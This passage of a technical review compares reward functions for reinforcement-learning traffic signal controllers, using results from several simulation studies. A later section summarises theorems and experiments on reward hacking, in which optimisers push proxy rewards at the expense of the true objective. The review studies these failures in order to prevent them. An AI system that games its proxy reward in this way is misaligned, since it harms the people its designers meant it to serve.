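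The table gives the average time, in seconds, that a vehicle spent stopped. "Demand-adjusted" means that the reward was scaled by an estimate of current demand.

| Reward or rule | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, demand-adjusted | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Time lost | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Change in time lost | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |
| Stopped time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
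| Stopped time, demand-adjusted | 6.70 | 9.60 | 17.68 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.32 | 9.51 | 21.33 |
| Vehicle-actuated control (no learning) | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

The paper reports identical numbers for two other rewards, queue length and demand-adjusted time lost. At least one set is probably a copying error, so neither can be used for comparison.

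Demand-adjusted speed did best at all three demand levels. Its lead over plain average speed was small, 14.33 seconds against 14.95 at high demand, and could be due to chance. Its lead over stopped time was far larger than the variation between tests. But because only the best of ten networks was chosen, the results don't show how often training failed. A reward that worked once in ten attempts could look as good as one that worked every time.

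### Why the evaluation metric made a poor reward

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues judged every controller by stopped time, but the controller trained on stopped time did badly. At high demand, its vehicles were stopped for 83% longer than those under the controller trained on demand-adjusted speed. A policy that minimised stopped time over the whole test would have done at least as well as any other on that measure, so either the training objective differed from the test measure or the network did not find the best policy for its objective.

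The training and test objectives certainly differed in horizon. The test counted every second of the run equally, while the training horizon was only about 3 seconds during green extensions. Over such a short horizon, the choice of measure affects how soon a good decision improves the reward. Speeds change as soon as drivers accelerate or brake, but stopped time accumulates only once a vehicle stands still, so a car crawling through a jam counts the same as one moving freely.

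Cabrejas Egea and colleagues mention crawling traffic as a possible reason for the result. They also suggest that stopped time and time lost make poor rewards because they accumulate over the period since the last action, whereas speed and queue length describe only the current moment. The table fits the crawling explanation better. Time lost also accumulates, but it counts slow movement as well as stops, and at high demand using it as the reward resulted in stops of 15.84 seconds, compared with 26.27 for stopped time.

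Learning problems probably contributed too. Dividing stopped time by estimated demand reduced the average stop at high demand by a third, from 26.27 seconds to 17.68. Dividing by a constant would only rescale the reward and leave the best policy unchanged. The estimate varies, so the argument is not exact, but such a large improvement from what is mostly rescaling suggests that the network had trouble learning from the original reward values.

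### Rewards for improvement

Seven earlier studies used rewards based on how much delay had fallen since the previous action. In the Manchester simulation, the two rewards of this kind were among the worst tested. At medium demand, switching the reward from time lost to the change in time lost lengthened the average stop from 9.23 to 13.48 seconds.

As shown earlier, a reward based on the change in a penalty has, in theory, the same best policy as the penalty itself. This still holds in Manchester, where decisions vary in length, because both versions apply the reward and the discount once per decision. The poor results therefore suggest that the controllers failed to learn that policy.

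A calculation shows why the change version may be harder to learn. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 vehicles are standing throughout, an extension of the green lasts 0.6 seconds and a phase change takes 12 seconds. The vehicles then wait a total of 12 vehicle-seconds during an extension and 240 during a phase change.

Under the time-lost reward, the controller receives −12 for an extension and −240 for a change. Under the change version, it receives −228 when it changes phase after an extension, because 12 − 240 = −228. The next extension brings +228, and further extensions bring 0. With γ = 0.8, the two large rewards add up to

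−228 + 0.8 × 228 = −45.6

This is one fifth of the original difference of 228, consistent with the algebra. But the network now has to estimate a small net effect from two large, opposite rewards, and a moderate error in either can be larger than the effect itself. Its input also doesn't always include the cause of a large reward, because the 12-second record may not cover the whole previous phase change.

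The results for queue length support this account. Queue length is measured at a single moment, so its change does not fluctuate with the length of the decision. The change-in-queue reward gave an average stop of 8.96 seconds at medium demand, close to the best rewards, but did worse than them at high demand, with 18.87 seconds.

### Throughput and the cost of changing too often

The throughput reward performed worst by far. Even in light traffic, stops lasted more than three times as long as under vehicle-actuated control. This fits the earlier calculation, in which counting departures per decision made constant phase changes optimal. But Cabrejas Egea and colleagues did not report how often this controller changed phase, and the emulated signal hardware enforced minimum green times, which limited how quickly any controller in the study could switch.

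The clearest case of signals changing too often came from a rule that involves no learning and serves the longest queue first. At low demand it was nearly as good as the best reward, but at high demand it led to stops of 21.33 seconds. According to Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, the rule ended a busy green as soon as the moving traffic was slightly less dense than the standing queue on the other road. The junction then lost too much time between phases.

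Vehicle-actuated control made the opposite error. It extended a green until the road's detectors had been clear for 1.5 seconds, which in heavy traffic kept the other road waiting. In the simulator, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues saw their best learned controller do better than either rule at switching when a waiting queue justified the change.

### A different ranking in a network

Speed was the best reward for a single junction simulated without its neighbours. In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues tested whether it would also work in a network. They gave each junction its own DQN in a SUMO model of Ingolstadt, Germany, calibrated to local demand. They trained 20 times with each of eleven rewards and compared the results with an implementation of MOVA, a commercial system common in Britain that extends green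 lights in response to traffic.

The table gives the average waiting time per vehicle in seconds. The last column shows the results when each car had a 50% chance of being duplicated.

| Reward or rule | Normal traffic, mean of runs | Normal traffic, median run | 1.5 times the traffic, mean of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, normalised | 28.8 | 21.5 | 174.4 |
| Total waiting time | 33.6 | 20.2 | 185.5 |
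| Longest wait × queue length | 40.9 | 20.8 | 117.6 |
| Longest wait | 45.4 | 20.5 | 182.4 |
| Queue length | 66.6 | 42.1 | 320.4 |
| MOVA (no learning) | 163.0 | 153.5 | 219.6 |
| Pressure | 274.8 | 239.8 | 652.3 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 1,301.6 | 1,380.3 |

In normal traffic, seven rewards beat MOVA, but the two based on speed and the two based on pressure did not. With 1.5 times the traffic, only the four waiting-time rewards in the table beat it. The figures for the worst controllers may be too favourable, because SUMO left out cars that had not arrived by the end of the simulation.

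Choosing the best run, as in the Manchester study, would probably not have made the speed reward competitive with MOVA. A quarter of the runs trained with that reward had average waits below 1,138 seconds, but 1,138 seconds is still seven times the average wait under MOVA.

Koohy and colleagues suggest that the cause was non-stationarity, meaning that the environment changes while a controller is learning from it. Each DQN learns which action works best for the traffic reaching its junction. When the DQN upstream changes its policy, vehicles arrive at different times and in different groups, so some of what the downstream DQN has learned no longer applies. As the downstream DQN adapts, it changes the traffic it sends to other junctions, whose DQNs then have to adapt too.

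They think average speed is especially vulnerable because an upstream signal largely controls how much traffic arrives and when. A controller's reward may fall with no indication of whether its own action was responsible. Junctions with little traffic would be affected most, because a few vehicles can greatly change their average speed.

Changing neighbours cannot be the whole explanation, since the controllers trained on waiting time faced them too. Koohy and colleagues propose that rewards containing waiting time make the outgoing traffic more predictable, but they do not report measuring this. They suggest future studies train each DQN on an isolated junction before connecting it to the others. If the speed reward then worked, that would support their explanation.

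The speed reward itself may also be at fault in a network. It averages speed without accounting for the number of vehicles, so ten standing cars and a hundred standing cars both score zero, and a nearly empty approach scores the same as a busy one if the traffic moves equally fast. A junction can therefore score well because a jam upstream keeps traffic away, even though the network is failing.

However, vehicles under this reward stood still for 1,282 seconds of an average 1,435-second trip, so many of the controllers probably scored badly on speed too, which would mean they had failed to learn. Running MOVA in the same network and scoring it on the speed reward would help to decide between the two explanations.

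It is equally unclear why pressure did badly. Koohy and colleagues suspect that it suits the irregular streets of a European city less well than the grids and long main roads where researchers had mostly developed and tested it.

### Long waits on side roads

At the higher traffic level, the best reward in Ingolstadt was the longest wait multiplied by the queue length. Koohy and colleagues attribute its success to how it treats side roads. A controller that learns only from queues tends to favour the direction with the most traffic, and a few cars crossing that flow may wait a very long time. Including the longest wait in the reward penalises the controller for ignoring those cars.

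The size of the advantage is less certain than the averages suggest. The median run with this reward had an average wait of 90.5 seconds, almost the same as the 90.9 seconds with normalised waiting time, but normalised waiting time had more very bad runs. In normal traffic, the four waiting-time rewards also had nearly equal medians, and most of the difference between their means came from runs in which training went badly.

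The normalised reward divides each vehicle's waiting time by the maximum waiting time and adds up the results. If that maximum is the longest current wait at the junction, the reward can improve when a single car is stranded. Ten cars that have each waited 30 seconds give a penalty of 10, but if one of them has instead waited 300 seconds, the penalty falls to 1.9. The controllers may not have exploited this flaw, and the low average waits show that they did not strand many vehicles. Koohy and colleagues did not report the longest individual wait, which would show whether the controllers stranded a few.

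### Removing the penalties for congestion

Removing terms from a combined reward one at a time can show how each affects the controller, which comparing whole rewards cannot. Yousef Alsaqabi of Kuwait University did this in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026). The full reward gives credit for each vehicle that crosses the junction and subtracts penalties for queue length and waiting time. The controller uses PPO to set the length of each green light at a simulated four-arm junction in Kuwait, with traffic based on hourly counts from the real junction.

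Alsaqabi trained a separate controller on each version and averaged the results over three demand levels, the usual level, 15% above it and 15% below it.

| Reward or rule | Average delay per vehicle (s) | Average queue (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Without waiting time | 30.7 | 12.9 |
| Without queue length | 32.7 | 13.7 |
| Throughput only | 76.6 | 30.0 |
| Vehicle-actuated control | 41.9 | 17.5 |
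| Fixed timetable | 49.1 | 20.3 |

Removing either penalty made the controller modestly worse, probably because queues and waiting times rise and fall together. Removing both made it worse than a fixed timetable. Each result is an average over five random evaluation seeds. This shows that the results hold across variations in the simulated traffic, but it is weaker evidence about whether retraining would give the same ranking.

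Alsaqabi concludes that without a congestion signal, the controller had no useful basis for dividing the green time. Throughput carries little information about delay here, because nearly every vehicle that arrives eventually crosses as long as the junction keeps up with demand. In the main experiment, a fixed timetable, vehicle-actuated control and the learned controller served 36,223, 36,227 and 36,228 vehicles a day, but their average delays ranged from 27 to 51 seconds.

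The throughput reward may also have led the controller to choose long greens. It counts vehicles per decision, and each decision covers one green of 15 to 60 seconds plus 3 seconds of yellow. With steady traffic, a 63-second decision serves 3.5 times as many vehicles as an 18-second one. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.995 per decision, whatever its length, so always choosing the longest green yields about 3.5 times the discounted reward of always choosing the shortest, even though both serve the same number of vehicles an hour.

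If all four phases run for the maximum 60 seconds of green, a cycle takes 252 seconds, and each vehicle's signal is not green for 192 of them. A vehicle that arrives at random has a 76% chance of having to wait, and the wait then averages 96 seconds, so the average over all vehicles is 73 seconds. The throughput-only controller had an average delay of 76.6 seconds. Alsaqabi did not report the green times the controller chose, so the match could be a coincidence, but rewarding only throughput would favour greens this long.

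A similar way of counting would favour frequent phase changes in Manchester, where changes were the longest decisions. In Kuwait, the longest decision is a 60-second green, so the same fault favours infrequent changes. The Kuwait controller could not switch rapidly back and forth between phases anyway, because it had to hold each green for at least 15 seconds and follow a fixed order of phases. The fixed order also prevented any approach from waiting indefinitely for a green.

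### Counting flickers

Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection*, penalised light changes and counted them. They were concerned that small random variations in traffic can trigger premature changes, which they call flickers. A peer-reviewed version of the preprint later appeared in *Applied Sciences*.

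They simulated junctions based on data from Aguascalientes in Mexico. Their reward is

R = −Q/(5,000 × p) − F/100

Here Q is the queue, F is the number of flickers and p is the probability that the controller assigned to the action it took. The reward falls by a further 0.2 if the lights change when there are no vehicles. When p is 1, one flicker lowers the reward as much as 50 queued vehicles do. When p is 0.1, the queue penalty is ten times as large, so the reward for the same traffic also depends on the probability the controller assigned to its action.

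Besides the penalty, their controller has a layer that adds random noise inside the neural network during training, to keep it from reacting to every small fluctuation. The noise could smooth out the estimation errors that make a light flip when traffic has barely changed, whereas the penalty raises the benefit a change must bring for the controller to choose it.

The flicker counts in the results are all changes of the lights, divided by 100. The table converts them back.

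| Controller | Light changes | Queue measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 502 | 2,497 |
| Standard DQN | 2,189 | 4,342 |
| Longest queue first | 800 | 3,970 |
| Fixed timetable | 2,067 | 4,118 |
| Self-organising lights | 0.1 | 4,723 |

The new controller changed the lights 77% less often than a standard DQN, and its queue measure was 42% lower. The queue figures are probably totals over time, since ten 800-metre lanes hold only about a thousand cars. Velasquez Ortiz and colleagues also report average waiting times, but these are exactly half the queue figure for every controller, so they are not independent evidence.

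The flicker measure counts every change, so it does not separate premature changes from necessary ones. A fixed timetable has more than 2,000 flickers, even though it cannot react to random variations in traffic. The self-organising lights, which follow a rule and do not learn, had the best flicker score because they almost never changed, but their queue measure was among the worst. Counting only greens that ended early while vehicles were still crossing would better measure what Velasquez Ortiz and colleagues wanted to prevent.

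They credit the noise layer with preventing overreactions and say that including flickers in the reward had a positive effect overall. However, they used the same reward for the other controllers wherever it applied. If that included the standard DQN, the penalty alone did not prevent frequent changes, and the improvement came from the noise layer or from other differences in design and training. They did not test their controller without the noise layer or without the penalty. Training versions with both, only one, and neither would show how much each reduces flickering.

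## Experiments that add the cost of switching to the simulator

Another kind of experiment keeps the reward the same but increases the time lost at each phase change in the simulator. If a controller that had performed well then performs badly, its earlier results depended on the simulator leaving out some of that lost time.

Su and Deng ran such an experiment in LightSim in February 2026. LightSim treats traffic as a fluid and divides each road into cells as long as the distance a car covers at full speed in one time step, about 14 metres for a one-second step. The flow from one cell to the next is the smaller of the amount the first can send and the amount the second has room for. A red light sets the flow across the stop line to zero. The model has no individual vehicles, so it cannot show hard braking or lane changes, but queues form and clear much as they do on a road.

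In the basic version, traffic arrives at a constant rate, and a queue moves off at full flow as soon as its light turns green. The extended version adds random arrivals and the 2-second start-up loss. Both versions include the 5 seconds of yellow and all-red at each change.

### Max-pressure control as a one-step-ahead rule

The extra switching costs worsened results most for max-pressure control, a hand-written controller. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For each movement, the controller subtracts the downstream queues from the upstream queue, weighting each downstream queue by the share of vehicles that will join it. It multiplies the result by the movement's saturation flow and adds up the products for each phase. The phase with the highest total then gets green until the next decision.

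The rule behaves much like a learned policy with γ = 0. Suppose the reward is the fall in the sum of squared queues. Moving c vehicles from a queue of x to a downstream queue of y changes that sum by

(x − c)² − x² + (y + c)² − y² = −2c(x − y) + 2c²

When the queues are long compared with c, the first term dominates, and it is proportional to the pressure. Serving the phase with the highest pressure therefore gives roughly the largest immediate fall in squared queue lengths. The calculation covers a single step and omits the time lost in changing phase.

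This omission dates from the rule's origin. According to Al Asif and colleagues, Tassiulas and Ephremides published the rule in 1992 for radio networks, where switching between links takes almost no time. Varaiya adapted it to traffic signals and proved in 2013 that it keeps queues bounded whenever any control could. Wang, Yin and colleagues point out in *Learning the max pressure control for urban traffic networks* that this guarantee, like Max-Weight's, fails when switching takes time.

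### The collapse with 5-second greens

Su and Deng simulated one hour at a single junction. The table gives the average delay in seconds and the number of vehicles that got through, first in the basic version and then with the start-up loss and random arrivals.

| Controller | Delay, basic | Delay, extended | Vehicles, basic | Vehicles, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure, 5 s minimum green | 1.09 | 40.73 | 3,531 | 3,271 |
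| Max-pressure, 15 s minimum green | 0.00 | 0.53 | 3,542 | 3,549 |
| Max-pressure with a switching threshold | 1.64 | 1.42 | 3,541 | 3,549 |
| Fixed timetable, 30 s greens | 0.67 | 0.61 | 3,540 | 3,547 |
| Self-organising lights | 1.13 | 4.77 | 3,537 | 3,538 |

The third controller changes phase only if the gain in pressure exceeds the cost of switching, which Su and Deng set at the sum of the yellow time, the all-red time and half the start-up time. This controller avoided the collapse without a longer minimum green time.

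The 2-second start-up loss probably multiplied delay by 37 because it pushed the junction's capacity below demand. Su and Deng's tests of heavier traffic without the start-up loss provide a way to estimate that capacity. When overloaded, the junction served 6,070 vehicles an hour under the fixed timetable. Traffic moved for 30 of every 35 seconds, so a junction that never lost time would serve about 7,080. With 5-second greens and 5 seconds of yellow and all-red, traffic moves half the time, which gives a capacity of about 3,540.

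The measurements agree closely. Max-pressure with 5-second greens served 3,546, 3,561 and 3,566 vehicles at three levels of demand, although the highest demand was nearly twice the lowest. In the main experiment, about 3,540 vehicles got through in an hour under most controllers, so demand almost exactly matched the capacity of 5-second greens. Max-pressure could just keep up until each signal change lost slightly more time. With that extra loss, the queue kept growing until the end of the hour, so the 40.73 seconds partly reflects the length of the run. With 15-second greens, capacity stays above 4,800 vehicles an hour even with the start-up loss.

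The collapse occurs even without a start-up loss. At a demand of about 4,250 vehicles an hour in the basic version, max-pressure with 5-second greens left 211 vehicles queued at the end, compared with 21 under the fixed timetable.

Su and Deng introduced the start-up loss and the random arrivals together, so the main experiment does not separate their effects. Random arrivals alone can lengthen queues at a junction that is already at capacity. However, if the arrivals follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 3,550 an hour, their standard deviation is only about 60. Over five runs, max-pressure with 5-second greens served on average nearly 280 fewer vehicles than the other max-pressure rules, so the start-up loss was probably the main cause of the shortfall. Testing each change separately would show how much each contributed.

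Su and Deng's comparison with SUMO does not confirm the collapse, since max-pressure had a delay of only 0.19 seconds, but they liken that version to their own rule with a switching threshold. Hsieh and colleagues provide better confirmation. They simulated six junctions in VISSIM, a commercial program that models individual vehicles. Each phase change used up 5 seconds, and the controllers could update the choice of phase every second. Plain max-pressure lost so much capacity to frequent changes that its queues kept growing at a level of demand that a modified version could handle.

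### Learned controllers with the same costs

Su and Deng also trained DQN and PPO controllers in both versions of LightSim, with five random seeds each. The reward was minus the total queue on the incoming roads, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward per step, basic | Reward per step, extended |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −5.23 | −8.89 |
| PPO | −6.89 | −10.96 |
| Max-pressure, 15 s minimum green | −7.90 | −11.27 |
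| Fixed timetable | −13.94 | −15.64 |

The extra costs made the task harder, but both learned controllers still scored better than the hand-written rules. DQN's lead over max-pressure with 15-second greens was large compared with the variation between seeds. PPO's lead was only 0.31, with a standard deviation across PPO seeds of 1.21, so the lead could be due to chance.

Su and Deng trained a new controller for each version, so their results show that deep reinforcement learning can cope with a switching cost that is present during training, but not what happens when the cost first appears afterwards. Running the basic version's controllers in the extended version without retraining would test this directly.

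Su and Deng trained a DQN in LightSim, recorded its typical green times and replayed them as a fixed timetable in SUMO. The greens lasted about 20 seconds for the busier road and 17.5 for the other, which suggests that this controller had not learned to switch the lights rapidly. The timetable cut average delay to 27.5 seconds, from 135.9 seconds with equal 30-second greens. The size of the improvement is doubtful, because elsewhere they report a delay of only 8.13 seconds for a fixed timetable at the single junction in SUMO. A replayed timetable also cannot react to traffic, so the test is weak evidence of how the network itself would behave in SUMO.

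Su and Deng also compared four rewards by training a DQN on each and scoring all four controllers on accumulated queues. The controller trained on pressure scored −16,762, better than the one trained on queues, which scored −25,099. The controller trained on throughput scored worst, at −41,435, although all four let through almost the same number of vehicles.

As with stopped time in Manchester, the reward that matched the test measure did not give the best score, so either discounting mattered or the network missed the best policy. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, half as long as the main runs. Pressure may therefore have been easier to learn from, in which case the result would reflect a failure of learning rather than a fault in the queue reward. The delay reward gave exactly the same score as the queue reward. In a simulator without randomness, this could mean that both controllers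 learned the same behaviour, but it could also be a copying error.

### How max-pressure research charges for lost time

Many researchers have modified max-pressure control to account for lost time, and Al Asif and colleagues compare their methods. One approach gives the current phase an advantage. Hsieh and colleagues change phase only if

(1 + B) × pressure of the current phase < highest pressure of any phase

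where B is proportional to the time lost in a change. They proved that this rule, combined with occasional network-wide decision times, keeps queues bounded at any demand that some rule could handle. In their VISSIM test, it kept up with 2,600 vehicles an hour on each main entry road, close to the theoretical limit. A timetable optimised with full knowledge of average demand managed only 2,200.

*Max-Pressure Controller for Traffic Networks Considering the Phase Switching Loss* (2025) uses a constant in place of B and reports about 16% less average delay than plain max-pressure in a SUMO simulation of a grid. The new controller also measured pressure differently and adjusted the length of each green light to the queue, so the constant may account for only part of the improvement.

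Liu and Gayah instead reduce the saturation flow of every phase that is not already green. If decisions are Δt seconds apart and a change of phase loses e seconds, they multiply that flow by (Δt − e)/Δt. The reduction is much larger when decisions are closer together. With e = 5, another phase needs 1.26 times the current phase's pressure to be chosen at 24-second intervals and 6 times at 6-second intervals. At 5-second intervals it could never be chosen, because the formula subtracts the whole loss from one interval, even though the new green may last much longer.

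Al Asif and colleagues applied this adjustment to six versions of max-pressure on a simulated grid of 64 junctions, with decision intervals from 6 to 24 seconds. The interval strongly affected delay, and the best interval differed between versions, so comparing them at a single interval can give a misleading ranking.

A fixed threshold has a different weakness. Suppose the two roads of the invented junction have equal arrivals and long queues, and the signal changes when the waiting queue exceeds the moving one by K vehicles. During a green, the difference between the queues shifts by 0.5 vehicles a second, so it takes 4K seconds to go from K in one direction to K in the other. A threshold of 5 vehicles therefore gives 20-second greens whether 20 or 200 vehicles are waiting. If demand requires longer greens, the queues keep growing because the greens stay the same length.

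Wang and colleagues avoid this by making the threshold rise with the total queue. The threshold must grow without limit, so that heavier congestion leads to longer greens and less lost time. It must also grow more slowly than the queue, so that a phase with much higher pressure still gets a green. The square root of the queue meets both conditions. On the invented junction, it would give 40-second greens with 100 vehicles waiting and 80-second greens with 400.

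Wang and colleagues proved that such a rule keeps queues bounded whenever demand is within the network's capacity, but their proof requires all junctions to decide together when to switch. They then let each junction decide for itself, weighted vehicles by their distance from the stop line, and used reinforcement learning to tune the threshold and the weights. Al Asif and colleagues report that, in SUMO, the version without learning had about 10% less total delay than an earlier max-pressure method, and the tuned version about 44% less. Neither version has a proof of stability.

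Other methods limit switching through the signal cycle. With a fixed cycle, the designer knows in advance how much time the changes will take, subtracts it and divides the rest among the phases according to their pressures. Many such methods guarantee every phase a minimum green, which prevents flickering and endless waiting. However, a fixed cycle cannot respond to vehicles that arrive after it has begun. Levin and colleagues let the cycle length vary up to a maximum and choose the changes by planning ahead, taking lost time into account. They show that looking ahead by one maximum cycle is enough.

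Al Asif and colleagues conclude that methods free to choose any phase generally move traffic more efficiently than cyclic ones, but may neglect quiet approaches. Robbennolt and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves the choice of phase free but limits how long any phase can go without a green. The field still has no standard way to account for the time lost when signals switch phases.

### Correcting the simulator or the reward

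The right fix for flickering depends on whether the simulator or the reward is wrong. If the simulator lacks dead time, adding it makes the delay from each signal change depend on traffic. At the invented junction, a change makes every waiting vehicle wait 7 seconds longer, which adds 140 vehicle-seconds of delay when 20 vehicles are queued and 14 when 2 are. A fixed switching penalty can match only one of these delays, so using it in place of the missing dead time would make the signal change too often in heavy traffic or too rarely in light traffic.

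A more realistic simulator does not by itself fix a reward that leaves out a harm, such as the extra fuel use and collision risk that come with flickering. In light traffic, for example, short greens may keep queues small even with realistic dead time. The designer has to add the missing harms to the reward or limit them separately, using a simulator that can represent them. LightSim cannot represent them, and Su and Deng recommend simulators that model individual vehicles for studying fuel use and safety.

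Making a simulator more accurate does not change a rule whose formula ignores switching costs. Max-pressure with 5-second greens performed badly in the extended LightSim, but it could not learn from the result. A learned controller can adapt, but only if its horizon extends past the dead time. With a shorter horizon, adding dead time may cause the controller to stop flickering and instead hold one green endlessly, as described earlier.

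## Theorems and experiments on stronger optimisation of a proxy

Engineers often give a controller that learns badly a larger network or more training. This should help if the reward is sound, but with a misspecified reward, a stronger learner may only get better at producing unwanted behaviour. Three theoretical results address when this can happen, and Pan and colleagues tested it by training increasingly capable learners on the same faulty rewards.

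### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes, each a number that people want to be higher. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. An optimiser maximises a proxy reward that covers only some of the attributes.

They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards.

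Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the omitted attributes at about 6.8 each, for a utility of 17.6. As the optimiser shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the omitted attributes reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

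In this example the loss stops there, because pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the conditions under which the loss has no limit. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and every sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute make such large changes undesirable.

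A side-road driver's wait can grow without limit, so a reward that leaves out the side road could in principle cause unlimited harm. Wear from switching is limited, because a signal can change at most once per decision.

The theorem does not predict that a particular traffic signal will do either kind of harm. It assumes that the optimiser gets as close as possible to the best proxy score, but a trained network may stop far short of it. It also gives no estimate of how much optimisation is safe. Until a junction is using its green time fully, shorter queues usually bring shorter waits and lower fuel use, so attributes missing from the reward may improve along with it.

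Two remedies follow from the same model. If the optimiser has to keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Designers can also revise the proxy regularly, if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. If the system could waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off at once.

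### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is impossible to improve a proxy at the expense of the true objective. Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its value under another. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

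J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen.

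This protection fails when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has a higher proxy reward than the second (0.5 versus 0) but a lower true reward (0.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums rise and fall together, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that score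 well on the proxy.

A PPO controller outputs probabilities, so the theorem applies to it if the traffic model has finitely many states. A trained DQN normally picks a single action in each state, which leaves a finite set of policies. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has at least one safe proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this proof to rule out a degenerate case. The result does not guarantee that the proxy an engineer has chosen is safe.

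Zheng and colleagues proved that, at a simplified junction, the summed queue ranks policies exactly as travel time does, which is the kind of match the theorem allows. If the sensors miss part of the queue, the measured queue will usually rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. But the difference between those policies may be tiny, and training may never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

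Simulators have the same problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real system. For example, a traffic simulator without dead time is exploitable if rapid switching scores higher than steady greens in the simulator but lower on the street. The paper proves that, over large sets of policies, essentially every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator.

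The paper also derives a horizon within which ranking errors above a chosen size cannot occur. At γ = 0, simulator errors cannot affect a reward that depends only on the current state and action, because nothing that happens later counts. However, such a short horizon causes other failures in traffic signal control.

### Why the true objective can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and every reward increases steadily in one direction across it. They assume that training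 roughly follows the path of steepest increase in the proxy reward.

In an invented example, a junction can serve up to 9 vehicles a minute, x from the main road and y from the side road. The designers value x + 2y, because drivers on the side road have usually waited longer, but the proxy is 2x + y.

Starting from zero, the steepest path adds two main-road vehicles for every side-road vehicle. Both rewards rise until the junction is full, with x = 6 and y = 3, where the proxy is 15 and the true objective is 12. After that, the proxy can rise only if main-road vehicles replace side-road vehicles. It reaches 18 when the side road gets no service, and the true objective falls to 9.

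The two rewards point in fairly similar directions, 37 degrees apart. At any angle below 90 degrees, the true objective rises at first if training starts away from the boundary of the solid. It can begin to fall only when the path meets the boundary and has to turn.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to derive a rule for stopping training early. The designers supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Training stops when

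(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward as a vector, after removing any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. At the invented junction, with θ = 37 degrees, the right side is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the junction is full and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops when the junction fills. Stopping there prevents the true objective from falling below 12, but the best possible policy, which serves only the side road, scores 18.

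They tested the theory on 30,400 combinations of rewards and small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but with an average loss of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. Lower discount factors were associated with slightly smaller falls, but the correlation was only 0.07, so a short horizon offers little protection.

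These experiments used exact planning methods rather than neural networks, and their 19.3% is not an estimate for traffic signals. To apply the rule, an engineer needs to know how far the proxy might be from the true objective and how often the controller visits each state. The theory also doesn't establish whether a deep learning algorithm will increase the proxy reward steadily enough to follow the predicted path.

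### Nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks

Pan and colleagues trained policies on tasks involving motorway traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they trained on a proxy reward and then scored the policies on a separate reward that represented the true objective. Skalse and colleagues describe the experiment as, to their knowledge, the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking.

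The table lists the nine proxies and what happened to the true objective as the networks grew.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | True objective fell | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
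| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of expense | Yes | No |
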